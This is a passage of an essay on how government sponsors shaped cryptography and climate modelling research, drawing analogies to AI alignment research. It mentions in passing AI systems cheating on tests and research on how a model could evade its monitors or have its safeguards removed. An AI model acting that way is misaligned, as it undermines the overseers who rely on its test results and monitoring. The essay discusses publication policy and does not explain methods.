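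Davida was the only member to dissent. He questioned the legality of the NSA's efforts, citing the Justice Department's opinion. He also argued that withholding results would harm the quality and direction of research, and that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. He advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

In practice the NSA asked for very few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers sent to the agency by 1982. Landau, writing roughly two years after the group's recommendations, gives a total of 35, so the two must have counted differently. Both report that the NSA raised concerns about only two papers, and Landau describes the suggested changes as minor. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA probably saw a fair share of them.

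These numbers don't measure how many authors avoided sensitive topics or kept their most sensitive papers away from the NSA. Landau reports that cryptology proposals to NSF rose by 10 per cent, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science. That is reassuring, but a two-year trend in proposals is weak evidence about what researchers had decided not to study.

The NSA was not satisfied either. Journals and the agency reviewed papers at the same time, so the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" result might be published before anyone could object. The system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it fell apart because people had found so many new uses for cryptography.

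### The fight over software

The government had much more success controlling products. In the 1990s it let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Many companies didn't want to maintain separate versions for home and abroad, so the export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used.

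Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1995 he sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. *Speech before the National Research Council Committee to Study National Cryptography Policy* (Steele, 1995) set out the EFF's view that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, with standards too vague to prevent arbitrary decisions. According to CyberLaw, the government answered that the case was about "the conduct of exporting a functioning defense article", not speech.

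Source code is hard to classify in these terms because programmers read it to learn from each other, but computers also run it as a working tool. The State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing printed encryption code, but required a licence to export a disk containing the same code.

A federal judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, after the government had moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department's rules. An appeals panel agreed with the judge 2–1 in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a single technical review. Authors could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. A court dismissed what remained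 of the case in 2003. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore put pressure on the government but left no binding appeals ruling, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the US Constitution protects source code as speech.

Industry had been pushing in the same direction. In 1996 a panel of academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs, working at Congress's request, called for looser export controls, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The panel's report, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), added that abolishing the controls would not by itself win foreign customers for American products.

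### Why openness won, and whether it would win again

Researchers won the fight over papers mainly because no law clearly stopped them from publishing and because they didn't work for the NSA. Commercial demand came too late to explain it. Inman recalled that for years there was "a supply but no demand" for strong encryption outside governments. By the 1990s companies wanted to sell secure software worldwide, and their lobbying probably did more than Bernstein's unfinished case to change the export rules.

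Alignment research has commercial uses too, since customers want AI systems that do what they ask. But companies have less commercial reason to publish alignment methods than they had to publish ciphers. Two companies' products need to use the same cipher to exchange messages, and buyers have good reason to trust a cipher that outsiders have tried and failed to break. A company with a better way to train its models can sell the models and keep the method secret.

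Philanthropists fund a lot of alignment research, so many researchers don't depend on government pay and could turn down a government grant with unwelcome conditions, as Adleman turned down the NSA. Researchers inside AI companies have less freedom, because their employer could agree to a government request for secrecy on their behalf. Outside researchers who study the inner workings of a leading model also need its developer's permission, whereas Hellman could do his mathematics without asking anyone for access.

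American courts would probably protect an alignment paper much as Justice Department lawyers in 1978 expected them to protect a cryptography paper. It is less clear whether they would protect the release of a trained model, since people don't read its billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. The Constitution also gives less protection to researchers who have accepted a grant with a review clause. In Britain, whose government is currently the larger funder, human rights law explicitly allows restrictions on speech for national security.

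Work abroad weakened American controls on cryptography because good ciphers came from many countries. In 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. Alignment research is also international. The Alignment Project alone drew applicants from 42 countries, and researchers anywhere can experiment on openly available models. But a few American companies own the most capable models, so the US government could restrict research on them more easily than it could restrict mathematics.

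A government would also struggle to review alignment papers the way the NSA reviewed cryptography papers. Wallerstein stressed that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and an agency expert enough to judge them. Alignment seems to be a far larger field, since the Alignment Project received hundreds of applications, and CAISI would have to review the field's papers on a small budget while also testing models.

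Governments also have less reason to want such a system for alignment research. The NSA lost intelligence whenever a foreign government learned to encrypt its messages properly, but the United States loses little if a foreign laboratory learns to stop its AI systems from cheating on tests. Inman's argument applies better to papers that show how to remove a model's safeguards or how a model could evade its monitors, because a hostile reader could use those results before anyone fixed the weakness.

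## What did secret research and defence money do to cryptographers' choice of problems?

The NSA mostly failed to stop academics from publishing, but it could still affect what they worked on. The agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, kept much of their research secret, so academics chose problems without knowing which ones the agencies had already solved. The US Defense Department also became a large funder of academic cryptography. Outsiders can trace some effects of the secrecy once an agency releases its files, but the effects of the funding are still disputed.

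### Public-key cryptography inside GCHQ

James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, before Diffie and Hellman. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and a year later Malcolm Williamson found a technique very close to Diffie and Hellman's. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this work. GCHQ kept it secret until December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died, when it released the first of six papers its staff had written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British claim.

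The public lost only about four years, because academics soon found the same methods themselves. GCHQ may have lost more by keeping the idea to a few people with similar concerns. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians did not see their discovery as a way to distribute keys, and never thought of digital signatures, which use the private key to prove who wrote a message. Businesses need both to deal with strangers, whereas an army already has couriers and a chain of command.

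In December 1977 Ellis wrote that GCHQ was only then considering applications, and that many people worried an enemy could pass off false messages as genuine. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had described digital signatures, which address that problem.

### A cipher hardened against a secret attack

IBM's Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's civilian cipher in 1977. The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness known only to the designers. Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 his team knew of a powerful unpublished attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the reasons secret because explaining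 the design would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES combines message bits with key bits using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For message bits *a* and *b* and a key bit *k*:

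(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key. DES then passes the bits through eight tables, each turning six bits into four. For a given input difference, a table's 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If most of those pairs produced the same output difference, an attacker could predict how the difference would travel through the cipher's 16 rounds and use successful predictions to work out the key.

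IBM therefore allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs to produce the same output difference, so a prediction for one table is right at most a quarter of the time. The designers also made each difference spread to at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker can avoid predicting a few rounds but still has to predict about 12, which involve about 19 tables. If we treat the tables as independent, the chance of predicting all of them correctly is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion.

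Academics began to rediscover the attack in 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. Their method was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. They later estimated that to break the full 16 rounds, an attacker would need the target's own machine to encrypt 2⁴⁷·² messages, or about 160 trillion. At a million bytes a second, encrypting that much data, about 1.3 million gigabytes, would take 41 years.

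Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys (about 72 quadrillion) takes more computation, but an attacker can do it on their own hardware with very little captured text. The key was this short because the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken about 20 months. DES resisted clever attacks better than its critics had feared but was weaker than it needed to be against exhaustive search, a combination that would have suited an agency with a large budget for computers.

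Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending his own cipher, but Biham and Shamir attacked DES without his help and found it unusually resistant, which supports his account. Still, the secrecy led some academics to spend their time reverse-engineering the tables, from which they recovered several of IBM's design rules. It also meant that designers elsewhere had to invent ciphers without knowing about one of the most important attacks on them. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and some of the first open work on differential cryptanalysis broke versions of it.

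### Dual_EC_DRBG

The secret behind DES's tables turned out to be a strength. The NSA seems to have used a later standard to hide a weakness.

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved four methods of generating them, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG that the NSA had promoted. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve with a rule for adding its points together. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and at each step it derives its output from *sQ* and the next *s* from *sP*.

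Suppose someone knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. They can take the output point and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first. The standard listed the points without explaining where *Q* came from.

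Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007, without accusing anyone. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, that described an effort to weaken encryption standards. The *New York Times* connected the documents to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using it that month and later removed it from the standard. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid $10 million to RSA Security, the company founded by RSA's three inventors, under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of the company's products. RSA Security denied ever intending to weaken its products. The case for a deliberate trapdoor is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published *d*.

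NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including Rivest, to review how it made cryptographic standards. In 2014 the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST published a new account of its process in 2016, with openness and transparency among its principles. The fault had been public since 2007, so NIST's failure to act on it came more from a lack of independence than from a lack of information.

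Snowden's disclosures also changed what some academics studied, even though no sponsor had called for proposals. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, and two colleagues studied how an agency could secretly replace an encryption program with a sabotaged version. They found that almost all the common schemes that use one shared key were easy to subvert, and that resistant ones were easy to design. The basic idea dated from the 1990s, but few people had pursued it. In his lecture on the field's ethics, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) said that papers inspired by Snowden were coming out quickly.

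### Who paid for the papers at CRYPTO?

In the same lecture Rogaway argued that military money was changing the field. He could find no statistics on it, so he went by hand through the proceedings of CRYPTO, one of the main academic conferences. He looked at papers that acknowledged American funding from outside the authors' institutions and counted those that named a defence source.

| Years | Share naming a defence source |
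|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | under 15% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2012–2015 | 65% |

He counted IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, as a defence source, although it sits outside the Defense Department.

The rise is too large to be an accident of counting, but it is weak evidence of how much of the money was military. Rogaway quotes an acknowledgement he considers fairly typical, which lists NSF, DARPA, the Air Force, the Navy, IARPA and Samsung. That paper would have counted as defence-funded even if NSF had paid for most of it. Even at face value, 65 per cent is well below the military share of physics funding that Forman and Kevles argued about.

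A few large programmes could also have produced most of the rise. The acknowledgement names DARPA's PROCEED, which paid for research on computing with encrypted data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 CRYPTO papers acknowledged American money in 2012–2015. One programme that funded ten research groups with five papers each could have lifted the defence share from 15 to 65 per cent. In that case the rise would reflect DARPA's strong interest in one topic, and the share might fall again when the programme ended.

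PROCEED funded work on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a company process a customer's data without decrypting it and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. Craig Gentry had shown in 2009 that this was possible, and cryptographers were excited about it before PROCEED's money arrived. Much of the money therefore probably went to people who already wanted to work on the problem, as Myers found with the NIH's targeted grants. It could still have drawn in students who would otherwise have chosen something else.

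Rogaway worried that homomorphic encryption was taking money and bright young researchers away from more practical work, and he thought it quite speculative whether the technique would ever be useful. He also thought it gave intelligence agencies political cover. In a 2014 interview, Dan Kaufman of DARPA imagined the government collecting everyone's data in encrypted form, counting how many people matched a search, and asking a court for permission to unlock their names. Rogaway called this "utter nonsense", partly because Kaufman had not made clear who would hold which key. Companies have since used forms of homomorphic encryption for narrow jobs such as private database lookups. Rogaway's practical objection therefore looks weaker now than in 2015, but his political objection doesn't depend on whether the technique works.

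### The grant behind RSA and the award the NSA opposed

The NSA also tried to influence civilian grants, with less success. According to a declassified internal history that Rogaway quotes, the agency reviewed Rivest's application for the grant that led to RSA, but the wording was so general that its staff "did not spot the threat" and returned it to NSF without comment. The Office of Naval Research also funded part of the work. Inman, the NSA's new director, then visited the head of that office to make sure the NSA would be consulted on all such proposals in future.

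Defence money helped pay for one of the most important civilian encryption methods because the grant was vague. If the NSA had reviewed the proposal more closely, it might have stopped the grant, or Rivest might have learned to write vaguer applications. The agency's reviewers would still have had trouble predicting which proposal would produce a breakthrough.

In 1996, the NSA tried to block an NSF award for Rogaway's research. Dana Latch, the NSF programme manager, refused the request and was annoyed enough to tell him about it. The project, which Rogaway's list of grants calls "Practice-oriented provable security", aimed to make mathematical proofs of security useful to people who build real systems. An agency that reads other people's messages might well dislike that, but the NSA's reasons are not on record, and Rogaway's account rests on what Latch told him.

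Both cases became public by luck, one because an official was irritated and the other because the government declassified a history. If a programme manager had quietly agreed to the NSA's request, the applicant would have received an ordinary rejection letter. Two known failures therefore can't show how often the NSA succeeded.

### Did sponsors starve privacy research?

Rogaway's larger claim is that cryptographers neglected tools for protecting ordinary people from surveillance, and that a major reason "may be" that government funders and most companies did not want progress there. The neglect itself is fairly well documented. In 1981 David Chaum published a way to keep eavesdroppers from matching senders with recipients. Messages pass through a series of relays that each remove one layer of encryption and shuffle the messages before sending them on. At about the same time Shafi Goldwasser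 and Silvio Micali published a mathematical definition of secure encryption.

By 2015 Chaum's paper had about 4,500 citations and Goldwasser and Micali's about 3,800. Rogaway compared the ten most-cited papers that built on each and found that the two groups had no journal or conference in common. The papers that built on Goldwasser and Micali's mostly appeared at the leading conferences on cryptography and theory, while those that built on Chaum's appeared in places that Rogaway had mostly never heard of. Privacy research had survived but moved to a different community.

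The timing is a problem for any explanation based on defence money. In 1993 two cryptographers were already remarking on how little attention Chaum's problem received, but by Rogaway's count defence funding was rare at CRYPTO until 2011. After a European conference in 1992, the NSA's reviewer noted the lack of new ciphers and new attacks on old ones, and wrote, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes". This shows that the agency welcomed the field's choices, but not that it caused them.

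Tor, a free network that hides who is communicating with whom, is the obvious counterexample to Rogaway's claim. It had about two million users a day in 2015, and its funders included DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the State Department. Rogaway replies that a large bureaucracy has conflicting aims, so one part of the government can support Tor while another tries to break it. He is right about governments, but his claim becomes hard to test if he can explain away any grant for privacy research in this way. The Navy also had a good reason to want the public on such a network, because if only government agents used it, anyone seen using it would be identified as an agent.

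Rogaway also says that Tor did not come out of the cryptographic community. This weakens his argument about funders, because it means defence money reached privacy research while academic cryptographers, most of them funded by someone else, were ignoring it. His own career also weakens the argument, since he never took Defense Department money, yet most of his NSF grants were for other kinds of cryptography. From 2017 to 2022, the NSF funded his project "Crypto-for-Privacy". One grant to a well-known critic, made after his lecture, is weak evidence of what the NSF would have funded in the 1990s, but it does suggest that this civilian funder did not oppose the subject.

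The explanation that fits best is one Rogaway gives elsewhere in the lecture, that cryptographers' own tastes pushed privacy research out of the field. They admired problems that came with clean definitions and proofs, while the privacy papers began with social needs. Rogaway doesn't accept that Chaum's problem was too hard to define precisely, because the field had welcomed a harder one, joint computation by people who don't trust each other, before anyone had defined it properly. Sponsors could have reinforced these tastes by funding theory and not privacy research, but his evidence doesn't show that they created them.

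### The discoveries of late 2026

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several cryptographers results that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found. The results concern lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions, which underlie the new "post-quantum" encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. Two weeks later Anthropic published four papers. One described a new quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

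The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) the same day. According to the assessment, the attack uses the repeating structure that makes some lattice systems efficient. Against today's standards it needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But if designers scaled the standards up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. Panel member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell told Shao (*Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*, 2026) that the papers contained "algorithmic ideas that we were not aware of". The panel advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption and urged NIST to standardise systems based on more varied mathematics,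 even if these are less efficient. Cryptographers had new problems to work on within a fortnight of Anthropic's first disclosure. The NSA and IBM, by contrast, had left them to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, which took more than a decade.

In a quite different announcement two days later, US officials said that several AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. But a joint statement with two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the government's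 call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that this discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, and that Britain had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms. Outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Both statements can be true, because the experts had not seen what Whitehouse was describing.

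There is a good case for withholding the details for now, because operators need time to replace the affected systems and Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a national security matter, out of criminals' reach. But after the DES tables and Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders have reason both to take the NSA's hints seriously and to doubt them. Some cryptographers will probably search for the weakness themselves, and may look in the wrong place, as those who searched DES for a trapdoor did. If the agencies publish the method once operators have switched, the harm to research will be small. If they keep it secret for as long as GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, academics will be designing ciphers until about 2050 without knowing of an attack that two governments and at least one AI company understand.

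## How did government sponsors shape climate modelling?

Climate modellers needed some of the fastest computers in the world, and governments paid for almost all of them. For most of the field's history, a modeller who disliked one agency's terms could only go to another agency. Cryptographers could turn a sponsor down more easily because they could do much of their work with pencil and paper.

A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere, and usually the ocean too, as a grid of boxes. Each box holds a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. The computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how much air, heat and moisture pass between neighbouring boxes in the next half-hour, updates the numbers and repeats. With boxes 250 km wide in 20 layers, the atmosphere needs about 160,000 boxes, and a simulated century takes 1.75 million steps. Clouds are much smaller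 than the boxes, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas that they adjust to match observations. Climate modellers average the results over many simulated years, whereas forecasters predict the weather on a particular day. According to the history of climate science published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), before computers even the best mathematical physicists could offer only plausible-sounding arguments about why the winds circulate as they do.

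### From weather forecasts to carbon dioxide

In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann persuaded the US Navy to pay for a weather forecasting project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Weather Bureau and the Air Force also supported it. Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb, and he saw that weather and explosions posed similar problems in the physics of fluids. He also hoped that good forecasts would make it possible to control the weather, which interested the armed forces as a possible weapon. In 1950 his team used the Army's ENIAC computer to make what Carbon Brief (2018) lists as the first computerised regional forecast. The model used 270 grid points across North America and took about 24 hours to compute each 24-hour forecast.

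The sponsors were patient. A joint forecasting unit opened in Maryland in 1954 and began issuing routine forecasts the next year. But the historian Edwards explains in *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs* that computer forecasts took more than a decade to become more accurate than those of experienced human forecasters. Meanwhile Norman Phillips, a member of von Neumann's group, built the first general circulation model, published in 1956. Von Neumann used Phillips's early results to argue for a permanent research group, and the Weather Bureau set one up in 1955 under Joseph Smagorinsky. It became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), which is now part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Weather Bureau had not founded the laboratory to study carbon dioxide, but in 1967 two of its scientists, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, used a simplified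 model to calculate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth's surface by about 2°C.

The Defense Department came back to the subject at the end of the 1960s, when its research agency ARPA, now DARPA, paid for a climate programme at RAND, a think tank that did much of its work for the Air Force. Officials worried that the Soviet Union might change the climate, for example by diverting rivers that flow into the Arctic, and wanted to predict the effects. RAND adopted a model from the University of California, Los Angeles. Congress had by then restricted military funding to research with a direct military purpose, and ARPA gave up the programme in the 1970s. Lawrence Gates, who had led the modelling, moved it to Oregon State University with civilian funding.

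In the late 1970s the Energy Department started a carbon dioxide programme because the government was planning to burn much more coal and needed to know the consequences. In 1989 it set up a centre for comparing climate models at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and made Gates its director. The following year Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which gave the US Global Change Research Program a basis in law. The programme coordinates research across federal agencies, and the law requires it to assess the effects of climate change on the country at least every four years. By the mid-1990s the agencies were spending about $1.8 billion a year under the programme, much of it on NASA satellites.

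The government's reasons for funding climate modelling changed from weather forecasting to climate warfare to coal, while Gates and others worked on much the same models throughout. Modellers could do this without misleading anyone because the same equations served each purpose. The early sponsors mainly affected how many modellers there were and how large their computers were. Governments had more influence on the models themselves once they began asking for predictions to use in climate policy.

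### Predictions for policymakers

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate science for them. Britain opened the Hadley Centre, a modelling laboratory, in 1990, partly to supply the panel with predictions. *History of climate modeling* (Edwards, 2011) describes a trend since the 1990s towards more comprehensive models that join the atmosphere to the ocean and other parts of the climate system.

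Shackley, Young and colleagues (1998), in *Uncertainty, Complexity and Concepts of Good Science in Climate-Change Modeling*, questioned whether large climate models deserved their dominant position. Many scientists assumed that the most complete model would give the best predictions and that officials needed such predictions to make decisions. Shackley and colleagues doubted both assumptions, because each process added to a model brings its own errors and approximations, and people often make sensible decisions without a detailed forecast. They thought large models and global climate policy had developed together and supported each other. International bodies that hoped to manage the climate wanted authoritative global predictions, which large models could supply. They proposed using simpler models that treat uncertainty explicitly, and illustrated the idea with the global carbon cycle.

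This choice matters because finer detail takes much more computing time. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples the number of columns and usually requires halving the time step too, so a run takes about eight times as long on the same computer. In that time, a laboratory could instead run the coarser model eight times with different assumptions about clouds and see how much the results varied.

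Policy demand probably strengthened a preference for comprehensive models that modellers already had. Smagorinsky's group was aiming for one in 1955, long before the IPCC existed. The IPCC also used simple models because the large ones were too slow to run for every emissions scenario, but it tuned the simple models to imitate the large ones. Ann Henderson-Sellers and Kendal McGuffie, who had written a textbook on the whole range of climate models, disputed the critics' picture of the field in a published reply.

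Government sponsorship had a clearer effect on what modellers tried to predict. A global average was enough to show that the world was warming, but planning a city's flood defences requires predictions of local rain, which models simulate much less reliably. Pirtle et al. (2010) describe the demand for predictions that can guide decisions as a powerful motive for investing in climate science. They warn that uncertainty will grow as models move from demonstrating warming to supporting local choices. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, argue that nobody can properly calibrate a model for a climate that has never occurred, so it is misleading to turn model results into probabilities for the real world. They still consider complex models a core tool for understanding the climate and part of the case that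 warming is a serious problem.

### The argument over flux adjustment

Policy deadlines also affected a technical dispute about joining ocean models to atmosphere models. Suppose that, in one part of the ocean, the ocean model needs 100 watts of heat per square metre to stay at its present temperature, but the atmosphere model supplies only 80. That patch of sea will cool, and over many simulated years the climate may drift far from the real one. In the late 1980s modellers began using flux adjustment, which would add the missing 20 watts. They calculated a correction for heat, and usually one for fresh water, for each place and time of year, and applied it in every simulated year.

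In some places the corrections reached tens of watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps only about 4 watts per square metre, so critics called the method a fudge. Its defenders pointed out that they used the same correction, *A*, with and without the extra carbon dioxide:

Warming = *T*(doubled CO₂, *A*) − *T*(normal CO₂, *A*)

The subtraction removes most of the effect of *A* if the climate responds roughly in proportion to small changes, but parts of the ocean may not. Enough extra fresh water could shut down the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north, and a correction to the fresh water might make that circulation look more stable than it is.

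Shackley, James Risbey and two colleagues questioned 19 modellers about the practice and published the results in 1999 as *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*. They found "pragmatists", who were willing to use adjustments to get usable projections, and "purists", who wanted to find and fix the physical errors first. Many respondents preferred to keep the discussion among modellers because they feared opponents of climate policy would exploit it. The study found that ideas about what policymakers needed influenced modelling practice, but differences in scientific outlook mattered at least as much. The sample was too small to show how common either view was.

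Around the turn of the century, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and the Hadley Centre produced models that stayed reasonably stable without flux adjustment, mainly because they represented the ocean better. These models still warmed when carbon dioxide rose, by amounts within the range of the earlier ones. This largely answers the charge that flux adjustment had created the warming. Flux adjustment had let the pragmatists give the IPCC useful results several years earlier. But the purists were right to keep working on the errors, and a sponsor who cared only about the next assessment would have had little reason to fund them.

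### Open models and secret data

Governments had little reason to keep climate models secret. The basic physics was in textbooks, and modellers benefited when outsiders found mistakes. RAND published a full account of its ARPA-funded model in 1971, and in 1983 NCAR released a model for universities to use. But modellers needed measurements to check their results, and the armed forces kept some of the best data secret.

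US Navy submarines had been recording the Arctic ice above them since 1958, partly because a submarine needs thin ice to surface through. Their sonar measured the ice's draft, its depth below the waterline, which is about 90 per cent of its thickness. Satellites could track the ice's area from the 1970s, but for decades they could not measure its thickness well. Modellers whose simulated ice covered the right area therefore had little way of knowing whether it was twice as thick as the real ice. The Navy kept the sonar records secret because they revealed where its submarines had been.

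In the early 1990s Al Gore, then a senator, persuaded the CIA to let environmental scientists examine its data. The agency gave about 60 of them security clearances in a programme that became known as MEDEA. The scientists looked for secret records that would help other researchers and pressed for their release. In 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 860,000 early spy satellite photographs. The Navy later began releasing its ice records after making the dates and positions less precise, so that scientists could study the ice without learning a submarine's exact route. It also took civilian scientists on several Arctic cruises in the 1990s.

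Drew Rothrock and two colleagues at the University of Washington compared measurements from three of these cruises with records from 1958 to 1976 at places where the routes crossed. In *Thinning of the Arctic Sea-Ice Cover* (1999), they reported that the average draft at the end of summer had fallen by about 40 per cent, from 3.1 to 1.8 metres.

Greg Holloway and Tessa Sou, two Canadian oceanographers, argued in 2002 that much of the apparent thinning was really movement. In their computer model, winds had pushed ice out of the central Arctic towards Canada, where the submarines had not measured it. Rothrock's group later used a much larger public archive of 34 cruises from 1975 to 2000. After separating the long-term trend from differences between seasons and places, the group found that the average draft had fallen by a third, from 3.42 metres in 1980 to 2.29 metres in 2000. The archive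 still covered only about half of the Arctic Ocean, but satellites that could measure thickness later found further thinning. Holloway and Sou were therefore probably right to doubt the size of the first estimate, but wrong if they expected the decline to disappear.

Secrecy had delayed this argument for many years. MEDEA reduced the problem at a modest cost, but it depended on political support. The CIA let it lapse under President George W. Bush, revived it around the end of the decade and closed it in 2015. The programme also put its members in an awkward position, because other scientists could not check conclusions based on data that only cleared people had seen.

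### Oceanography on the Navy's money

*Science on a Mission* (2021), by the historian Naomi Oreskes, examines how US Navy funding shaped oceanography, mainly at Scripps, Woods Hole and Lamont. During the Cold War the Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, mostly by sound. Temperature and salt content change how sound travels through water, so the Navy paid oceanographers to measure both in great detail. Climate modellers later used some of what the oceanographers learned about the physical ocean.

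Oreskes argues that Navy funding produced ignorance as well as knowledge. Oceanographers learned much less about life in the sea, which mattered less to the Navy. Navy secrecy also restricted detailed depth measurements of the sea floor, so when Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen of Lamont mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s, they published an artist's view of the landscape instead of an ordinary contour map. Oreskes thinks such restrictions slowed the acceptance of continental drift. Some senior scientists at Woods Hole thought work for the Navy was crowding out their own research, and partly for that reason they tried unsuccessfully to remove their director in the early 1960s.

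A climate project of the 1990s shows both sides of Oreskes's argument. Walter Munk of Scripps and his colleagues planned to measure ocean warming by timing sound from loud underwater sources off California and Hawaii, using expertise that the Navy had paid for. Sound travels roughly 4.6 metres per second faster for each degree the water warms. It takes about 55 minutes to cross 5,000 km of ocean, and warming the whole path by a tenth of a degree makes it arrive about one second earlier. Biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales, and the project stalled while scientists studied the risk. Oreskes connects the dispute to the Navy's legacy, since physical oceanographers knew how to send a sound across the Pacific but had little idea what it would do to the animals there.

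Her evidence is strongest on secrecy, where she can point to existing measurements that geologists could not use. It is harder to say what oceanographers would have studied without the Navy, the same baseline problem that divided Forman and Kevles over physics. Marine biology might have been a larger share of a much smaller field. But the Woods Hole revolt is better evidence of distortion than anything Forman had, because the scientists said at the time what work they would have preferred.

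### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

A field with one main funder can also lose that funder. In 1981 the Energy Department withdrew money it had promised to James Hansen's climate group at NASA, soon after his work appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*. Hansen later said he had to let five people go. President Trump's second administration has tried to make much larger cuts.

The administration targeted the national assessment first. In April 2025 it dismissed nearly 400 volunteer scientists and other experts who were preparing the next edition. The 1990 law did not protect the assessment's staff and authors. The previous edition came out in November 2023, so the next is legally due by November 2027.

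The same month, the Commerce Department ended nearly $4 million in awards to Princeton, GFDL's university partner, saying some of the work promoted "exaggerated and implausible climate threats". In June, according to Eos, the administration asked Congress for no money for NOAA's climate research in 2026. The Office of Senator Cantwell (2025) listed GFDL among the laboratories that would close. ProPublica reported that the National Weather Service's forecasts also rely on GFDL's models, so closing the laboratory to stop climate research would damage weather research too.

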